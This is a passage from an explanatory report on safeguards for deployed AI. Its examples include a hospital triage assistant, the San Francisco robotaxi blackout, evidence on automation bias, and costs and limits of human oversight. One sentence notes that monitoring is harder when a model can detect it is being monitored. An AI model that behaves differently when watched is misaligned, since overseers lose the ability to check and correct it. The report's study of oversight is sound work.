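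The checker should also give its score before it sees the first model's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model gives more weight to a wrong answer from an outside source if the answer matches the model's own tendencies. So a checker that sees the first score is most easily misled when it is prone to the same error as the first model, which is when the hospital most needs a second opinion.

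### Checks that fail for different reasons

Buyers who want several models can select them by behaviour instead of by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used data compression to measure how differently 38 models write. Groups of five chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require questions with known answers. Training a second model on another hospital's records might also help, if those records don't contain the same errors.

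A check that involves no AI can differ from the triage model much more than a second model can, so it may catch more errors even if it is cruder. Suppose a simple rule misses a random 10% of the triage model's errors. Errors then get past both for 2% × 10% = 0.2% of patients, compared with 0.62% for a second model that is far more accurate than the rule but shares 30% of its failures with the first model.

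No check is independent in every respect, so the hospital has to ask what each one shares with the model.

| Second check | What it can catch | When it fails along with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Errors peculiar to the first model | The input is wrong, or the case is hard for most models |
| A fixed rule, such as an alert whenever oxygen is below 90% | A low score despite a dangerous reading | The reading is out of date |
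| A fresh measurement with a hand-held oximeter | A frozen monitor feed | Cold fingers distort both devices |
| A formal check that every waiting patient is on the list, in order of score | Software that drops or misplaces a patient | The score itself is wrong |

A formal check uses logic or mathematics to establish that an output meets a precisely stated condition. It can be extremely reliable, but it can't establish that a patient is urgent, because nobody can state that condition precisely. The oximeter row is another example of redundancy without diversity, since both devices shine light through a finger. Counting the patient's breaths would be a more independent measurement. A nurse who looks at the patient gets information that none of the devices provide, although people have their own weaknesses as a second check.

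Designers can also require differences instead of hoping for them. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky argue that giving teams different instructions is presumably better than just keeping them apart, but note that managers have little but intuition to guide them. For triage, the hospital could decide from the start that its second check must not use the monitor feed.

### What a second component costs

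Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports the computer scientist Lui Sha's view that a fixed budget is almost always better spent on one good version than on three that vote. AI coding agents have weakened that argument by making extra versions cheap to produce. A second triage model remains expensive, because the hospital must pay to use it and must test it on its own patients.

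Checking also takes time. If the screen shows a score only after both models have finished, every score is delayed until the slower model is done. The hospital can avoid most of the delay by showing the first score at once and raising an alert if the second conflicts with it.

Nurses would then have to settle the cases where the two models disagree. With the figures above, exactly one of the models is wrong for about 2.8% of patients. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, that means five or six disagreements daily, and more on busy days, when nurses have the least time.

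The software that compares the scores can also fail. If it lost 1.4% of patients from the list, the department would be no better off than with a single model. A fixed rule and a repeat measurement are simpler to build and test than a second model, and they share fewer causes of failure with the original model. Most hospitals should probably try those first and add a second model only if past cases show that it catches errors the simpler checks miss.

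## Detecting failure during operation and falling back safely

A second check can show that a triage score is wrong, but the hospital still has to decide what happens to the people on the waiting list. Engineers plan for this in advance. They define the conditions under which the system may run and prepare a fallback, which is a simpler or manual way of delivering the service. They then add a monitor that detects when those conditions no longer hold and write a rule for switching to the fallback.

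### The operating range

An operating range is a written statement of the conditions in which a system may work unaided. Makers of self-driving cars call it the operational design domain. It typically covers areas, types of road, speeds and weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes each licensed company's range on its website, as the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) notes in a filing to the state's utilities commission.

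The range for the triage assistant might be limited to adult patients, shifts with at least two triage nurses, and oxygen readings no more than three minutes old. Software can check the age of a reading, and a manager can check the roster. "Patients similar to those in the training data" would be a poor entry because nobody at the desk could tell whether it applied.

A regulator can also narrow a system's operating range. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

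### Monitors and switching rules

The simplest monitors check a condition directly, such as how old a reading is. It is harder to detect that a patient is unlike those the model was trained on. A monitor can measure how far the patient's data lie from the training data, or treat low confidence from the model as a warning sign. Neither method would catch the frozen oxygen feed, because its last value looks normal, and both might raise a needless alarm about a healthy 103-year-old with a sprained wrist. Monitoring is harder still when a model can detect that it is being monitored.

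An alarm achieves little without a switching rule. In OpenAI's lapse of September 2026, the monitoring worked but nothing stopped the training run automatically.

The hazard determines how fast the system must switch to its fallback. The hospital's analysts required that when a patient becomes urgent, someone able to act must know within five minutes. With readings due every minute, the sequence takes up to four minutes if the software withholds the score after three missed readings and a nurse responds within another minute. Waiting for ten missed readings would break the requirement even if the monitor never made a mistake.

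The hospital also needs a rule for switching back. If the feed keeps dropping out and returning, scores will appear and vanish every few minutes, and nurses may lose track of which list to follow. The software could wait for ten minutes of continuous readings before it shows scores again.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Most monitors have a threshold that someone must set. Suppose the assistant scores 10,000 patients and gets 50 wrong. At a sensitive setting, the monitor flags 90% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones. At a less sensitive setting, it flags 60% of the wrong scores and 0.5% of the right ones.

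| Setting | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% |
| Strict | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38% |

The sensitive setting catches 15 more errors and raises 448 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra error caught. If a nurse takes two minutes to check an alarm, each extra error caught takes about an hour of nursing time. That is worthwhile if the error is a missed heart attack. But a department that sees 200 patients a day would get eleven alarms daily instead of one or two, and eleven out of twelve would be false. Nurses who start to dismiss alarms will miss some of the errors that the monitor caught.

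A better model makes this problem worse. If only one score in 2,000 were wrong, the sensitive monitor would still raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The hospital would have good reason to choose the strict setting, or to look for a monitor that uses different information.

### Abstaining, limiting actions and undoing them

A model can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose the assistant misranks 20 patients in 1,000. If it abstains on the 100 cases where it is least confident, and those include 12 of the 20 errors, the error rate falls from 2% overall to 0.9% on the remaining 900. Nurses have to assess the 100 patients it skipped by hand. They can plan for that number, but a flu outbreak or a new brand of monitor could make the model abstain on 600 patients instead.

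Limits on the assistant's actions can limit the harm from errors that both the monitor and the model's confidence miss. The hospital could apply the aircraft carrier's rule to the assistant as well as to the nurses, letting it move patients up the list by itself but only suggest moving them down. The hospital could also freeze the list if the assistant reorders more than ten patients in a minute, since patients' conditions rarely change that fast.

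Rollback means undoing actions the system has already taken. It requires a record of the earlier state and a way to find later decisions that relied on a faulty decision. Staff could restore the order of a waiting list in seconds, but they could not undo the delay for a patient with a heart attack who had already spent an hour at the bottom of it. If the assistant could also divert ambulances, nobody could undo a diversion after the ambulance had reached another hospital. Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, or at least a short delay during which someone can cancel them.

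### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, who doubted that three voting programs were worth their cost, developed the Simplex architecture with colleagues in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers trust. A small decision module chooses between them.

The module can intervene before the complex controller fails. Engineers first work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller could still bring the system to safety. The module allows an action only if every state that could follow from it is recoverable, and otherwise hands control to the simple controller.

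Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second whose simple controller can only brake. If braking takes half a second to begin and then slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 30 metres

With 60 metres of clear road ahead, the complex controller can keep driving. As that distance approaches 30 metres, the module must apply the brakes. It does not need to identify the obstacle, so engineers can verify the module and the brakes without verifying the complex controller.

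Whether the module brakes in time depends largely on what it counts as an obstacle. At the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, the same formula gives about 50 metres, less than half the distance at which the car detected the pedestrian. But to brake in time, the module would have had to treat anyone moving towards the lane as already in it, and it would then also have braked for people about to stop at the kerb. The distance measurement must also be right, since both controllers rely on it.

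Simplex also needs a safe state that a simple controller can reach. For a car, this usually means stopping. An emergency department can't stop, so the closest equivalent for the triage assistant is graceful degradation, in which the service loses functions one at a time instead of all at once. If one patient's oxygen reading is missing, the assistant flags that patient for a manual check and keeps ranking the rest. If the whole feed fails, fixed rules about age and complaint replace the scores, with paper as the last fallback.

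### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

The cars' fallback for dark signals was to treat each one as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn, as human drivers learn to do. In some cases a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Remote assistants give advice but do not steer, and the car waits for their reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

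This worked again for the first few hours. Signals began to fail at noon, but Waymo reported no notable trouble at them until about 5 p.m. Then requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or recall them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

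Waymo's managers told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that they had not stopped service sooner because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic and Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, The Voice of San Francisco reported. During the outage, city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

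The published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help |
| Over 96% | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself |
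| At least 63 | Cases in which people had to retrieve a car |

SFCTA's account of the hearing says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. The figure is almost certainly the number of stops, which would average nearly two per car. The 63 retrievals are 4% of those stops, which is consistent with Waymo's figure of 96% for the rest.

Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. As Waymo points out, the count also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and some retrieved cars had parked out of the way. But a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count as one. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, which would be the best measure of the harm.

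### When every car needs help at once

Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff because mobile networks were down. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no apparent software fault in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

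An invented example shows how a backlog like this can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every five hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The number of staff busy at any time is the number of cars multiplied by the minutes per request and divided by the minutes between requests:

1,000 × 1 / 300 = 3.3

The company employs ten people per shift to be safe. If the requests are independent, more than ten will arrive in the same minute only about once a day, so ten looks generous. Then the power fails, and each car has to ask after every six minutes of driving:

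1,000 × 1 / 6 = 167

The ten people can still answer only ten requests a minute. Before long, about 60 cars are driving, ten are getting an answer and 930 are standing still, each for about an hour and a half. Even with 70 staff, half of the cars would be waiting at any moment. No car has malfunctioned, and each request would have been harmless on its own. The cars have a common cause of failure, like two backup models that read the same frozen feed, and past records of independent requests would not reveal it.

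Waymo has not published how many requests it received that day. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If answering took a minute, as in the example, they could handle one request per vehicle every 43 minutes, which may be enough on a normal day. The city could not rely on telephoning instead, because Waymo's emergency hotline was also slow to answer, which Waymo blamed on the same surge.

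An emergency department can face this on a smaller scale. On a normal night, the assistant might abstain on three patients an hour, and a nurse who needs two minutes for each would hardly notice. If the whole monitor feed fails while 30 people are waiting, two nurses need half an hour to assess them all. The department could shorten the wait for the sickest by starting with complaints such as chest pain, or by calling in a third nurse. It should size and rehearse its fallback for a full waiting room, when the fallback will be needed most.

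### Whether stopping is safe

Several robotaxi companies told US Senator Edward Markey's office that their cars often go into a "minimal risk condition" if they cannot reach remote staff in time. This typically means pulling over, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. On the night of the blackout, some of Waymo's cars instead waited in intersections for an answer.

According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which relies on a person to take over. The scale reserves level 4 for cars that can reach a safe condition without human help.

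The cars could also have had a second fallback, such as pulling over after two minutes without a reply. This would have kept some of them out of the intersections. But hundreds of cars might then have looked for kerb space at the same time, so even this rule would need to be tested with the whole fleet.

### The fixes

Waymo told the utilities commission in January 2026 that it had made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the company added at the March hearing that it now keeps a line to the city open during large events. Waymo would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

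Fewer requests mean shorter queues. In the invented example, ten staff would be enough if each car sent a request at most once every 100 minutes. But reducing requests also moves the threshold described earlier, because the cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. The check matters most where the four-way-stop rule is wrong, such as where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did during the blackout. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and at intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

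Outside experts have called for safeguards beyond software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman would also impose extra permit conditions on fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Linking the conditions to fleet size makes sense because 800 stalled cars can obstruct a city's ambulances far more than one can. Koopman has also suggested disaster drills with city officials, which would show where queues form before a real emergency such as an earthquake.

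### Later shocks and undetected hazards

Later events have tested Waymo's general readiness, though not its fix for dark signals. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of the company's cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that crews had to tow several that ran out of battery. This time the cars shared a need for charging and tow trucks.

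The company acted earlier when a storm flooded streets on 18 November. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Taking cars off the road beforehand is a sensible way to protect a limited fallback. Several cars still got stuck in the water and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

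These incidents also give some idea of how well the cars detect unfamiliar situations. During the blackout, many cars requested help at intersections they could probably have crossed alone. In other cases, cars went ahead when they should have stopped. At least two drove over lit fireworks on 4 July, and one of the cars caught fire. California's regulator found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures.

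Detecting a wrong answer from the remote staff is a separate task. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned assured it that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. This case disproves the blanket assurance, though it is little evidence of how often such failures happen.

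Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, so their operators should have enough data to measure detection rates well. But all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff step in. To make a table of missed errors and false alarms for robotaxis like the one for the triage assistant, an outsider would need that figure and the number of times a car should have asked for help but did not.

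## Human oversight as a safeguard

Most of the fallbacks described so far end with a person, such as a nurse who looks at a flagged patient or a remote assistant who tells a robotaxi to go ahead. But "human oversight" covers several jobs, and someone who does one well may be unable to do another.

### Approving, supervising and taking over

A nurse who approves decisions confirms each change the triage assistant proposes to the waiting list before it takes effect. A nurse who supervises lets the assistant reorder the list by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A nurse who takes over sorts the patients without the assistant, because the servers are down or the hospital has switched it off.

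| Job | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Enough to look at each patient | The readings, their age and the patient | Judging urgency well enough to disagree | To refuse, even if the queue grows |
| Supervising | Attention throughout the shift, and enough warning to act | Patterns across many patients, such as a sudden run of low scores | Knowing how the assistant tends to fail | To override it or switch it off |
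| Taking over | A few minutes to rebuild the list | A current record of who is waiting | Sorting a full waiting room unaided | To call in more staff |

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff had the authority to approve the cars' requests but too little time.

The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps without help. They argue that agents work faster than anyone can follow, so the people overseeing them lose first their concentration and then their skill. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence for each part of this claim comes from other work.

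### Automation bias

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A nurse makes an error of commission if she leaves a grey, sweating patient at the bottom of the list because the system gave him a low score. She makes an error of omission if she never looks at him because no alert appeared. Requiring her to approve each decision guards mainly against errors of commission, because she has nothing to approve when no alert appears.

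*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the errors lowered scores even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

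The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from losing useful help. Other experiments suggest that bad advice is also worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations lowered accuracy well below the unaided level among 223 health professionals. Experience helps somewhat. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, wrong suggestions cut correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

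People also make some of the same mistakes as AI without seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Doctors and AI probably found the same cases misleading, much as a shared cause can make a backup model fail along with the main one. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their top three 12.3 percentage points more often.

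Several earlier calculations assumed that a nurse catches 80% of the assistant's errors. In this study, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave a different diagnosis only 44% of the time, which is easier than finding the right one. The cases were deliberately hard, so the 44% does not carry over to triage, but a hospital should measure how many errors its nurses catch before relying on the 80% figure.

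Policymakers have rarely asked for such measurements. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". Green found that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. That research predates today's models, but the 2025 and 2026 trials give little reason to revise the finding.

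### Whether people and AI do better together

A check that misses many errors may still be worthwhile if the nurse and the assistant together outperform either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results in different units, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

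Across 370 comparisons, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone. The shortfall varied widely with the task and with whether people or AI were better at it.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
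| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is how a hospital would normally use a triage assistant.

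Most of that AI was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) update their work with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result matches an analysis done by hand on different papers, so its direction is probably right.

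Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show why combining human and AI answers can improve accuracy so little. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of their questions correctly. People, drawn from a pool of more than 420, were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have reached 77.8%. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence reached only 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should decide.

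The participants were not experts, but expertise does not guarantee a gain either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those using a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Better models will more often outperform the people checking them, and combinations of people and AI have done worst when the AI was better than the person. The physicians in the 2024 trial had only the same written cases as the model, whereas a nurse can see that a patient with a reading of 97% is turning blue. The updated analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, but it supports having the nurse check what the assistant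 can't see rather than score every patient a second time.

### Whether people lose the skill to take over

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience was not the reason for the fall.

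A before-and-after comparison cannot show what the rate would have been without AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The patients in the second period may therefore have differed from those in the first, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred or how long the doctors had spent looking. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also saw the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

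In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their skill may have declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Data from similar centres without AI during the same months would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

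Follow-up studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, while inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant. But the Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a lapse in attention that occurs only while people are used to having help could have worn off among the Norwegian doctors.

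*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, which is closer to the Polish situation because only half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. Together, the studies make loss of skill a plausible but unconfirmed risk, and none of them concerns triage.

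### Showing reasons and uncertainty

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's score helps a nurse spot a bad one. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too.

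Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how the format of GPT-4's explanations affects diagnostic accuracy. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis.

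Step-by-step reasoning may have helped radiologists mainly by making correct advice more convincing, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned this way. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors, but when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses seems to have made them less cautious, even though it looks more cautious than a single answer. They followed its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases.

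Warnings about uncertainty have better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models probably notice an inserted error more easily than one they would have made too.

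### Judging first, planted errors and practice

People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. A hospital could therefore hide the AI's score until the nurse has entered her own. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, in which designs that forced people to think harder about the AI's advice reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, though participants liked these designs less. If scoring first added one minute per patient, a department that sees 200 patients a day would need more than three extra hours of nursing time daily. Scoring first would also give the hospital a continuous record of how well its nurses sort patients without the AI.

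Hospitals can measure staff vigilance by planting known errors. Liu and colleagues propose exercises that contain plausible mistakes, but cite no test of whether such exercises improve later work. The method is a sound but slow way to measure vigilance. If a nurse catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so the hospital should pool results across the whole team. It should also use a practice list, because a fictitious emergency on the live list could draw a doctor away from a real patient. An exercise with errors in one case in four will probably keep nurses more alert than a real shift with errors in one in fifty.

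Liu and colleagues also recommend regular tasks without AI and rehearsed outages, and Mitchell and colleagues add rotating overseers and organised ways to preserve skills. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting hints about whether practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if the AI did cause the decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. In Japan, results were stable with a similar mix of examinations with and without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Whether or not rehearsals preserve individual skill, they are still worthwhile because a hospital can use them to check that its staff can run the department on paper.

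### Limiting how much one person reviews

The clearest recent evidence on workload comes from software developers, whose AI agents ask permission before running commands. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often approval works.

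Developers could instead approve a whole plan once, or see prompts only for risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that only screening by risk was claimed to combine high security with low fatigue, and that no product on the market used it. These studies also don't test a fixed limit on decisions per person, so a hospital would have to work out its own.

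An estimate of the workload can at least rule out oversight that no one could carry out. If the assistant changes each of 200 patients' positions on the list five times a day, a nurse who spends one minute approving each change would need almost 17 hours a day. If she approves only moves down the list, as under the aircraft carrier's rule, and those are a tenth of the total, she needs less than two hours.

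### When a human check makes results worse

A nurse can also change a correct score to a wrong one. Let e be the share of scores that are wrong, c the share of those that she corrects, and f the share of correct scores that she spoils. Her check reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a nurse reviewing the assistant's scores corrects half of the wrong ones. If the assistant gets 10% wrong, she reduces the total number of errors as long as she wrongly changes fewer than 5.6% of the correct scores. If it gets 2% wrong, the limit falls to 1.0%. A nurse who clearly improved the results with last year's model could therefore make them worse with a more accurate model this year, even if her judgement is unchanged.

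However, counting errors is too crude for triage. If a nurse wrongly moves a patient up, other patients wait a few minutes longer, but a patient she wrongly moves down may die. This is another reason to require a second opinion before a nurse moves anyone down. Most of her mistakes will then only delay other patients, so her oversight may be worth having even above the 1.0% limit.

A human check can also do harm before anyone uses it, by making a weak model look acceptable. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant with a 10% error rate because it expects nurses to catch 80% of the errors, which would reduce the rate to 2%. If the nurses catch only 30%, the rate is 7%. A model with a 2% error rate and no check would have been safer. Green argues that oversight policies in general create "a false sense of security" and so legitimise tools that agencies should have rejected or improved.

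### Whether oversight mainly moves the blame

Green also argues that these policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability to front-line workers. The operator whom prosecutors charged after the Tempe crash was in much the same position. A hospital that requires a nurse to confirm every score can blame her when a patient dies, whether or not she had time to check the score.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, and show evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. If the agency were relying on a nurse to notice errors, it would need evidence that nurses do notice them, as it would for any other claim in a safety case.

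Requiring both kinds of evidence can delay the use of helpful tools. An assistant might put patients in a better order on average even though nurses seldom catch its mistakes. In both meta-analyses, people with AI did better on average than people without it. Under Green's rule, a public hospital could not use such an assistant until it had found a form of oversight that works, and its patients would meanwhile wait in a worse order. The rule makes more sense where a single mistake can ruin someone's life, as with the Dutch benefit accusations, than where a nurse can correct a wrong ranking in seconds.

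A hospital can adopt part of the idea without public approval. It could record how many planted errors its nurses catch and how many approvals each nurse handles per shift. The senior doctor who can switch the assistant off could then sign the figures every quarter. If a nurse later missed the kind of error that most of her colleagues also miss in exercises, investigators would have good reason to start by examining the decision to rely on her.

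## Managing updates, drift and incidents

A hospital that measures how many errors its nurses catch this quarter cannot assume the figure will be the same next quarter, because the triage assistant may have changed. Patients vary with the seasons, the provider updates its model, and engineers rearrange servers. Any of these can cause silent degradation, in which the scores get worse but the screen looks normal.

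### Causes and ways to detect them

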